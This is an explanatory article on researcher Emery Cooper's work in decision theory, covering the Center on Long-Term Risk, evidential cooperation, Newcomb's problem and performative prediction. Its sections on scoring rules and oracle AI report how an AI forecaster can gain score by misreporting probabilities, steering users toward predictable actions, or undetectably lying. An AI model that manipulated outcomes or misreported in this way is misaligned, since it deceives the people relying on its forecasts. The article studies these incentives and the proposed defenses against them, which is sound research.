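# Emery Cooper: career and research in decision theory and cooperative AI

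## Emery Cooper's career and the ideas behind the research

Emery Cooper is a researcher in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and in game theory, which covers choices whose results depend on what other agents do. Cooper worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that researches how to reduce the worst risks of suffering posed by advanced AI, and later published from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Much of Cooper's work is relevant to cooperative AI, a young field that studies how to get AI systems with different goals to cooperate.

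A database of computer science authors lists four papers by Emery Cooper from 2023 to 2025. One is about forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. Another is about whether an agent that weighs only the causal effects of its actions could still choose well if it thought it might be a simulated copy of itself. A third studies programs that run one another before they act. The fourth is a 2024 paper titled *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*.

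### From summer fellow to research lead

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of a student group in Switzerland and operated for years as the Foundational Research Institute. In 2016 its researchers coined the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022). The organisation moved to London in late 2019 and took its present name in 2020.

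The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Cooper as a 2020 summer research fellow, in the first group of fellows CLR took on. The three-month fellowship drew 67 applications for 11 offers, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. By the end of the year, CLR had hired six people for its research team, with Cooper as one of four full-time researchers. CLR credited the fellowship with at least four hires, and four of the six people hired (Cooper, Alex Lyzhov, Julian Stastny and Jia Yuan Loke) are also listed as 2020 fellows, so the fellowship very probably led to Cooper's job. There is no public record of Cooper's degrees or of how they came to the subject.

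In 2021 Cooper replaced Lukas Gloor as a manager of the CLR Fund, which makes grants mostly to individuals in the s-risk community and held about 597,000 Swiss francs that December. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports this change and a new structure in which three Research Leads had wide authority and set their own priorities. Cooper was one of them and worked alone, while Jesse Clifton ran a group on the causes of conflict and Daniel Kokotajlo had a research assistant.

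Cooper had two priorities for 2022, both concerning acausal reasoning, which takes account of agents whom one cannot affect but whose decisions are correlated with one's own. The first involved evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that these correlations may let agents gain by cooperating even though they cannot interact. Cooper wanted to investigate the argument that ECL should change which causes people prioritise, and to identify the claims that argument depends on. The second was to evaluate how much acausal interactions matter to people trying to reduce s-risks. The practical question was whether to favour work that improves cooperation between agents who can affect each other or between agents who cannot.

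Cooper spent most of 2022 on ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk's review of that year also credited Cooper with work on anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world, and on agents with a limited ability to introspect. Cooper and Oesterheld were writing a paper with the working title "Towards >2 player epsilon-grounded FairBot", which extended an earlier result by Oesterheld on programs that simulate each other.

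Very little of this was published at the time. CLR's lists of published research include nothing by Cooper for 2020 or 2021, and only the unfinished paper with Oesterheld for 2022. This was partly because CLR thought that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, and so left much of its research unpublished. But its staff also admitted that Cooper and Kokotajlo had accumulated "a large number of unpublished ideas to be written up", and that they had been less successful here than they would have liked. The number of papers Cooper published is therefore a poor measure of what they did at CLR, though outsiders can check little else.

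For 2023, Cooper planned to finish writing up the ECL research, write some general posts on common confusions about ECL, and complete the program paper. CLR was short of money going into that year and had cut its planned budget by 30%, and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts.

Cooper left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) at some point after this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) still lists CLR as Cooper's affiliation. A staff list that CLR published after choosing its 2023 fellows includes Cooper only among the former fellows. Neither document gives a reason for the departure. The next dated record is *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (December 2024), which lists a Carnegie Mellon affiliation and email address for Cooper. That paper generalises the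 same earlier result of Oesterheld's as the unfinished paper in CLR's review of 2022, so Cooper probably began the project at CLR. Cooper's job title at Carnegie Mellon is undocumented, as is any post in 2025 or 2026.

### The links between CLR and Carnegie Mellon

Cooper's two co-authors both belonged to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Vincent Conitzer, whom the university had recruited from Duke University. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, he describes the lab's aim as creating foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. He starts from the premise that engineers can build AI agents that differ fundamentally from strategic human beings, so many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even belief formation begin to fail.

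CLR had ties to this lab from the start. Oesterheld was a researcher at CLR from 2016 to 2018, and later became FOCAL's assistant director while doing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. (He has since moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to his profile at MATS, an AI safety training programme.) In 2021 the CLR Fund gave him a scholarship for graduate study in computer science. Cooper became a manager of the fund that year, but CLR did not record which managers approved the grant or whether Cooper was already one of them.

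The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and FOCAL are also connected through funding. From 2020, CLR's staff advised the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new nonprofit later renamed Polaris Ventures. Based partly on that advice, CERR gave Carnegie Mellon $3 million to establish FOCAL. It also committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, and three CLR staff members formed the team that launched it. The foundation then made its first major grant, $500,000 to FOCAL, according to its *Announcements*, and it lists the grant as running from 2021 to 2025. CERR was also a main supporter of CLR, which warned at the end of 2021 that it might face serious difficulties without CERR's continued support.

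So the same funder supported Cooper's employer in London and the lab of their later co-authors. That does not show that anyone arranged Cooper's move, but it does mean that Cooper moved within a small circle of people who already worked on the same problems. These connections also appear in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), whose authors include Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and Conitzer, but not Cooper. They thank Cooper for discussion and comments, and CLR for computing support.

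### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Nearly all of Cooper's work goes back to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by testifying. The payoffs below come from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), which uses them for a more elaborate game between twins. Higher numbers are better, and the row player's payoff comes first.

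| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A suspect who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better by 2 either way, but if both suspects follow this reasoning, they get 2 each instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

In this dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Each player can therefore make a gift that is worth more to the receiver than to the giver, but can't make it depend on getting one back.

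In another version, the two suspects are identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason about such problems in much the same way but still cannot communicate. Should their similarity affect what Dorothea does?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), it should not. CDT is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Suppose Dorothea thinks Theodora will cooperate with probability *q*. Nothing Dorothea does can affect Theodora's choice, so she must use the same *q* to evaluate both of her options. Cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 2, so Dorothea should defect whatever *q* is.

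Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that gives the best expected outcome conditional on choosing it. Here Dorothea asks what she would expect Theodora to do if she learned that she herself had cooperated or defected. Suppose the twins make the same choice with probability *r*, whichever choice Dorothea makes. Her expected payoff is then 3*r* given that she cooperates, and 2*r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 3*r*, given that she defects. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when *r* is greater than 5/6. With perfect twins, *r* is 1, so she expects 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

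EDT recommends cooperation only above this threshold, though some people take it to favour cooperation in general. With these payoffs, an agent who follows EDT will defect against somebody who matches their choice only four times in five.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A powerful predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

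An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The choice cannot change that, and either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. An agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is $1,000,000 conditional on one-boxing and $1,000 conditional on two-boxing.

This problem has the same structure as the twin game, with the predictor in Theodora's place. The predictor's act matches the agent's without being an effect of it. But the stakes are more lopsided, so a less accurate predictor is enough. If the predictor is right with probability *a* for either choice, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when *a* exceeds 0.5005, whereas the twins had to match more than five times in six.

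Cooper and colleagues also judge the choice by what the agent would have wanted to commit to before entering the problem. The policy with the highest expected value from that earlier standpoint is the ex ante optimal policy, and in Newcomb's problem it is to one-box. This is awkward for CDT, because an agent who follows it will predictably depart from the policy they would have wanted to commit to. A defender of CDT can answer that the predictor has set up the problem to reward irrational people, and that once the agent faces the boxes, the rational act is still to take both. Philosophers remain divided on this.

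### Cooperating with agents one can never meet

Cooper and others at CLR thought the disagreement might matter a great deal in practice because of ECL. It would have little practical interest if it only concerned thought experiments about twins in cells and million-dollar boxes. Oesterheld set out the idea of ECL in 2017, while he was at CLR, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

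*ECL potential objections and FAQ* separates the argument into two premises. The first is that the universe, or a multiverse, may be very large. The second is a decision theory on which one should cooperate with a near-twin. Many people accept these premises but think neither makes a practical difference, since we can affect only a small part of a large universe and near-twins are rare. But a large enough world would contain many agents who reason much as we do. In such a world, a person who decides to help these agents with what they value has some evidence that the agents, facing the same question, will decide to help with what that person values.

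These agents are strangers, and nobody would match a stranger's choice five times in six. But a tiny correlation is enough if the world is large enough to contain many such agents. Take the earlier payoffs, where cooperating takes 2 from you and gives someone else 3. Suppose that a thousand distant agents face the same decision, that each one's cooperation would be worth 3 to you, and that your cooperating raises your estimate of each one's chance of cooperating by one in a thousand. Your expected gain is 1,000 × 3 × 0.001 = 3, which is more than the 2 you give up. The weak point is the assumption that each stranger's cooperation is worth 3 to you, because a distant civilisation would have to guess what you care about and would have many other strangers to please.

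CLR tentatively concluded that an agent should perhaps act to maximise an impartial weighted sum of the values of agents across the universe, one that depends little on the agent's own values. CLR called this sum the compromise utility function, and part of Cooper's research in 2022 was working out how to construct it under different assumptions. If the conclusion holds, it affects which causes to support, which is why Cooper is interested in cause prioritisation. For instance, it becomes much more important that an AI system cooperates well with agents whose values differ from its own, even if the system already does what its makers want.

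The name is a little misleading, as the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out, because one can accept ECL without accepting EDT. Functional decision theory, on which what matters is a logical connection between two agents' choices, arguably supports ECL too, though CDT mostly does not.

The main objection is that ECL depends on CDT being wrong, or at least on a good chance that it is, and CDT has a lot of support among academic philosophers. We have long experience of using causation to guide our actions and much less experience with near-identical twins in cells, so perhaps we should not trust our intuitions about the twins.

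*ECL potential objections and FAQ* contains a reply by Sylvester Kollin, a 2022 summer fellow at CLR. Kollin argues that CDT goes wrong even in cases that don't involve twins. His clearest example comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You must take one of two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is true if the past already determined that you would choose Bet 2, and false otherwise. Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and you cannot change the past, so Ahmed holds that any theory worth calling causal must recommend Bet 1. But P is false if you take Bet 1, so you lose $1, whereas you would have won $1 by taking Bet 2, because P would then have been true.

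A commenter on the FAQ argued that taking Bet 2 makes P true, so a sensible causal reasoner would take Bet 2 and there is no problem to solve. But P is about how the world was before the choice. Saying that the choice makes P true allows something very like influence over the past, which causal decision theorists usually want to rule out. Some of them have instead amended the theory to handle the case, and there is a dispute over whether it is a genuine decision problem. The commenter also objected more generally that thought experiments of this sort hardly ever count as evidence. That objection is harder to dismiss, because the reply consists almost entirely of thought experiments.

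Still, the reply only has to show that high confidence in CDT is unjustified, and it probably does. If acausal considerations have enormous stakes because the world is large, even a modest probability that CDT is wrong could change what one ought to do. Some people see this as a Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff overrides every ordinary consideration. The FAQ answers that neither a large world nor a non-causal decision theory is very improbable.

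However, large stakes do not settle which way to act. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers, assuming a 10% chance that acausal influence is real. If it is real, the value of some action lies anywhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. If it is not, the same action is worth 10²⁰. The overall expected value then ranges from about −5 × 10⁴⁹ to 10⁵⁰. The ordinary benefit of 10²⁰ is negligible by comparison, and one still does not know whether the action is good or bad. For somebody choosing between causes, this may be a worse problem than the dispute over CDT. To narrow the range, one would have to know what distant agents value and how much weight each should get, the questions the compromise utility function was supposed to answer.

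## The 2023 paper on predictions that change their own outcome

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a predictor that has already made its forecast. Cooper's 2023 paper considers the predictor's position when people read the forecast and act on it. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, some readers will withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Economists had argued about such forecasts for decades before Perdomo and colleagues named the phenomenon "performative prediction" in 2020.

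Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues presented the paper at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein contributed equally, and the other two authors were Cooper, then at CLR, and Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto. The four did not record who proved which result, so Cooper's share is unknown. They asked whether any way of rewarding forecasts would lead an expert, human or AI, to report honestly when the forecast itself affects the outcome.

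### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probability they reported and what then happened. The rule is proper if honest reporting maximises the expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. It is strictly proper if only honest reporting does so.

One example is the quadratic score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is minus the squared difference between the outcome and the reported probability *p*. (The paper uses a rescaled version with the same incentives.) A forecaster who believes rain has a 70% chance expects −0.21 from reporting 0.7 and −0.25 from reporting 0.9, so exaggerating lowers the expected score.

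If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*). The first term penalizes error. The second penalizes unpredictability, and is largest when *q* is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. An ordinary forecaster can't affect the second term, but one whose report changes *q* can improve the score by making the event more predictable.

As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose that a report of *p* makes the event's probability, *q*, equal to 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Only a report of 0.6 is still accurate after people react to it, and Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a fixed point. Substituting 0.3 + 0.5*p* for *q* gives an expected score of 0.1*p* − 0.3, which is highest at *p* = 1.

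| Report | Resulting probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting that the event is certain, even though its probability after that report is only 0.8. The error lowers the score by 0.04, but the event also becomes more predictable, which raises the score by 0.08.

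Another common rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers maximise this score when they train language models to predict text. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the distortion in the same example is milder. The best report is about 0.82, which makes the event's probability about 0.71.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scoring rules can encourage manipulation when there are two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores higher. They also showed that if the relationship between report and outcome is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost surely not a fixed point, leaving aside reports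 that give some outcome a probability of zero.

### How large the error can be

The error does have a limit. Let *L* be the most that the event's probability can change per unit of change in the report, which is 0.5 in the example. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is *p*, which for the quadratic score is −*p*(1 − *p*). With two outcomes and smooth functions, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most

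*L* × |*G*′(*p*)| / *G*″(*p*).

For the quadratic score, *G*′ is 2*p* − 1 and *G*″ is 2. In the example, the bound allows an error of 0.25 at a report of 1, and the actual error is 0.2. When *L* is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the bound divided by 1 − *L*. In the example, that maximum is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. With more than two outcomes, the bound has the same form but uses the length of *G*'s gradient and the smallest curvature of *G*.

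By this formula, the error is small if the scoring rule's *G*″ is large compared with its *G*′. An exponential function meets this condition everywhere. If *G*′ is e^(*Kp*), then *G*″ is *K* times as large, and the error is at most *L*/*K*. So with two outcomes, someone who knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough *K*.

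The drawback is that the incentives are very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when *L* is 0.5, *K* must be 50. A small misreport near 2/3 is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal misreport near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way might be much worse at forecasting near 1/2, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They also proved that every rule that guarantees small errors has this problem, with stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

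This remedy fails with three outcomes, where no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every situation with a given *L*. A report on three outcomes can vary in two dimensions, and along some paths the honest score *G* stays the same. The proof uses a situation in which moving the report along such a path shifts the real probabilities towards a higher score. The forecaster then gains by misreporting, whichever proper scoring rule the principal chooses.

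When the influence is small, the proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 0.013 × *L*, which would hardly matter to most users of a forecast. The true minimum error could be much larger, but the paper does not prove that it is.

### What the simulations found

To estimate the typical size of errors, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations in which the outcome probabilities depended linearly on the report. With two outcomes, they varied the fixed point and the influence, which ranged from 0 to 1. Their error bounds were exact in the worst case for influences up to 0.5, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic score.

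For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random relationships between report and outcome and calculated the best report under the quadratic score. They dropped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. Wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1. The average distance between the report and the fixed point was 0.152.

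Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from giving all five outcomes equal probability. This fits the formula, because under the quadratic score a forecaster gains nothing from slightly shifting the probabilities when all outcomes are equally likely. These results don't establish how often real forecasts would be this wrong, since the random relationships are not models of banks or elections, and a forecaster with little influence would make much smaller errors.

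### Objectives that lead to fixed points

The forecasters described so far choose the report that scores highest after counting its effect on the outcome, which the literature calls performative optimality. The alternative is performative stability, which means that a report scores best when the probabilities it brings about are held fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

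A simple way to find a fixed point is to keep replacing the report with the probability it produced. In the worked example, starting from 1 gives 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and the sequence approaches 0.6. This method always works when *L* is below 1.

Gradient descent can do something similar. At each step, the training procedure calculates how changing the report would change the score while treating the outcome probabilities as constants, so the model is not rewarded for influencing them. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post Cooper co-wrote with Treutlein, Oesterheld and others, had presented the idea in January 2023.

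The paper adds two further routes:

- **No-regret learning** compares a forecaster with an imagined rival who knows the probabilities that the forecaster's reports bring about, but not which outcomes will occur. Both receive scores on the same outcomes. Under mild conditions, the forecaster's average shortfall goes to zero exactly when the average prediction error does.
- **Prediction markets** come close to a fixed point if every trader is small, because a small trader gains little by moving the market. A large trader can still distort the price.

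The dispute between CDT and EDT is relevant here when a report is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. In that case, a forecaster who follows CDT takes the outcome probabilities as given and can settle only on a fixed point, while one who follows EDT picks the report with the highest score conditional on making it.

None of these methods guarantees what a trained model will do. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final score would again favour manipulation, as would choosing between training set-ups by their accumulated scores. When in use, a model may also optimise for a different objective from the one its training encouraged.

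### When the accurate forecast is the harmful one

An honest prediction at a fixed point may still lead to a bad outcome. In the paper's bank example, the probability of a run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The quadratic score gives an honest forecaster −0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the forecaster is indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. If the forecaster can report any probability, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This scores −0.054 and raises the probability of a run to about 0.95.

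Stable reports don't solve this. Repeated updating leads to 0.1 from a starting report below 0.6 and to 0.9 from one above it, so what happens to the bank depends on the starting report. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that honesty is not enough. They suggest using such a system only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, or having it predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

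This matters for AI because some researchers hope to make powerful systems safe by limiting them to answering questions, a design known as oracle AI. If such a system maximises its score, it has an incentive to steer events even though nobody gave it a goal about the outside world. This incentive need not arise in ordinary training on historical data, where the model's answers can't change the outcomes. But Hudson (2024) argues in *Joint Scoring Rules* that it could still appear, for instance if a model learns to search for high-scoring answers, or if competition between companies favours models whose forecasts come true.

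### Later work on the problem

One response is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the number of infections with and without a lockdown. If the forecast affects infections only through the choice of policy, the number of infections under each policy no longer depends on the forecast. But the forecaster can still influence which policy people choose. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, another succeeds a quarter of the time, and the user takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is −0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the user takes the second, and the expected score improves to about −0.19. The lie goes undetected because the user never tries the first action.

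Hudson deals with this by using two or more forecasters and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the user towards a more predictable action then raises every score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. In toy experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way became steadily more accurate, while models trained without competition became less accurate overall as they learned to steer the user. The theorem assumes that all the forecasters have access to the true probabilities, which real systems would not have.

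In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij extended the 2023 analysis to conditional forecasts and proved that ordinary scoring rules generally fail there too. They solve this by estimating the penalty for unpredictability and removing it, leaving only the penalty for error. In the worked example, the best report would then be 0.6. The method also works for events with more than two possible outcomes. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the method scores a forecast on several observed outcomes instead of one. For yes-or-no events, the estimate needs at least two observed outcomes under the same forecast and conditions, which may be feasible for daily traffic but not for a single bank run.

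Boeken and colleagues also address accurate but harmful forecasts. They propose paying the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the user, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The user must state what they value and know roughly how much better the best action is than the alternatives.

Two papers from 2026 consider who should choose between multiple fixed points. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose never training a predictor on the consequences of its own answers. Separate software would choose between fixed points using written criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, criteria that favor less harm would select 0.1. The proposal still depends on somebody defining harm correctly and the predictor estimating it accurately.

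Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. His example is a startup whose chance of success has fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and is 0.4 if the system gives no answer. The basic rule is to report the smallest set that stays correct whichever part of it readers believe. Here that set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because readers who start from 0.4 move down towards 0.1. A second version includes every fixed point and reports the range from 0.1 to 0.9. This range favours none of them but gives the founder very little information, and announcing it leaves the startup with about a 41% chance of success.

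## The 2024 paper on causal decision theory and simulated copies

After the 2023 paper, which looked at prediction from the forecaster's side, Cooper and colleagues returned to Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice. Their November 2024 paper, with Cooper as first author, asks whether an agent could follow causal decision theory (CDT) and still take one box, the ex ante optimal policy, just by changing its beliefs about who and where it is.

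The idea had been around since the mid-2000s. A very reliable predictor might work by running a detailed simulation of the agent and watching what it chooses. The simulation would have the same thoughts as the real agent, so somebody facing the boxes can't tell which of the two they are. If they are the real agent, one-boxing costs them $1,000. If they are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. With a credence (degree of belief) of one half in each, one-boxing is better by

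0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Here the agent controls either the prediction or the act, but doesn't know which, whereas under functional decision theory a single choice determines both.

The argument assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to get the money. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) reaches the same figure of $499,500 but examines this assumption more closely. If simulated agents were indifferent to the real agent's winnings, they should choose as though they were real, and CDT would again favour two boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation thinks almost exactly as the real person does and is never sure that it isn't that person. Cooper and colleagues build the assumption into their model by giving the agent one set of preferences over how the whole situation ends.

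### Halving and thirding

The right credences are less obvious when the predictor is only 75% accurate. Cooper and colleagues model such a predictor with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability one half. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. An agent who one-boxes finds the million 75% of the time, and an agent who two-boxes finds it 25% of the time.

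The question of how likely the agent is to be the simulation has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. The puzzle is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

Halfers answer one half, because Beauty knew she would wake up either way, so she has learned nothing new. Thirders answer one third, because only a third of her awakenings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated this many times. The agent in Newcomb's problem likewise makes one choice after heads and two after tails.

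| Who the agent might be | Gain from one-boxing | Credence under halving | Credence under thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent, after heads | −$1,000 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Real agent, after tails | −$1,000 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulation, after tails | $1,000,000 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Expected gain** | | **$249,250** | **about $332,667** |

CDT favours one-boxing under both rules, but only thirding matches the calculation the agent would have made in advance. In that calculation, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. The agent makes 1.5 choices on average, and multiplying the advantage a thirder assigns to one-boxing by 1.5 also gives $499,000.

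With other stakes, the two rules can lead to different choices. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would still be $100,000 better ex ante. A causal reasoner who accepts thirding would expect to gain about $66,667 by one-boxing and would do so, while one who accepts halving would expect to lose $50,000 by one-boxing and would take both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fits better with halving. An agent who follows EDT already treats their choice as evidence about what every copy does, so giving extra weight to the world with more copies counts those copies twice. In the original 75% case, the advantage of one-boxing is $499,000 under EDT with halving and about $665,667 under EDT with thirding. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, accordingly study EDT with a form of halving and CDT with thirding.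 But *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with thirding or a related rule, against both the double-counting objection and the charge that such an agent would accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

In its general form, thirding makes the credence in each position proportional to the expected number of times that position occurs. Two economists proved in 1997 that CDT with thirding permits every ex ante optimal policy whenever everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Here, CDT "permits" a policy if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else has nothing to gain by acting differently at the current decision. Cooper and colleagues wanted to extend the theorem to predictors and twins who are not exact copies.

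### A twin who acts like three simulations

They describe these looser relationships with a dependence function, which takes an agent's policy (a probability for each available act) and returns the policy of something else in the world, such as a predictor or a twin. For the 75% predictor, if the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the box is full with probability *F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*.

The paper's main example is a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma between the twins Dorothea and Theodora, with the same payoffs as before. This time somebody gives Theodora a sleeping drug that stops her forming memories, and wakes her twice to face the decision. Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

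*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora's probability of cooperating rises from 1/6 when Dorothea is sure to defect to 5/6 when Dorothea is sure to cooperate. Theodora behaves exactly as if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora wakes twice, so there would be six simulations, and a thirder assigns credence 6/7 to being one of them and 1/7 to being Dorothea herself.

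If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). It then changes Theodora's probability of cooperating by 2/3, and this helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening. When both awakenings go well, Dorothea gains 3. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

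(6/7) × 3 × (2/3) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *F*(*p*) − (1/7) × 2.

This is zero when *p* is about 0.36 or 0.88, and CDT permits both of those policies. It also permits certain defection, because the gain is negative when *p* is 0. It does not permit certain cooperation, since a single simulation can't change a unanimous majority. Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)². (The paper's main text omits the square, but the appendix has it.)

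| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante payoff | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Under the theorem, CDT permits a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the ex ante payoff, to first order. The best policy always meets this condition. Other local maxima also meet it, and a minimum can too, so CDT can permit even the worst policy.

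Dorothea is unlikely in practice to stay at the worst policy, which is to cooperate with probability 0.36. If her probability is slightly higher, cooperating looks better to her and she moves up towards 0.88, and if it is slightly lower, she moves down to 0. But an agent who starts out inclined to defect will remain so, and CDT gives her no reason to look for a better policy.

The same trap exists in Newcomb's problem. Neal considers a predictor that simulates the agent three times and predicts the majority choice. The best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. But by his formula, an agent that is certain to two-box would expect to lose $250 by switching, because one vote out of three can't change the prediction, so it keeps two-boxing and gets $1,000. The trap is narrow, because an agent that gives one-boxing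 a chance above about 1 in 6,000 will find it the better choice and move towards the best policy.

### When exact simulation is impossible

A finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function only if it is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that one can write without negative coefficients. Theodora's function qualifies despite its minus sign, because it can be rewritten using both *p* and 1 − *p*:

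(1/6)(1 − *p*)³ + (1/2)*p*(1 − *p*)² + (5/2)*p*²(1 − *p*) + (5/6)*p*³.

The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) doesn't qualify. A twin with this function always cooperates when the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and never cooperates when the agent is certain to defect. But however many times the twin simulates the first kind of agent, every simulation might defect, and the twin then couldn't distinguish it from the second kind.

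In the second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random, so she cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She believes that Theodora will cooperate at both awakenings with the same probability, which means Theodora's probability of cooperating at each awakening is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1. Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, and her best policy is to cooperate for certain. But a square root is not a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations can match it exactly.

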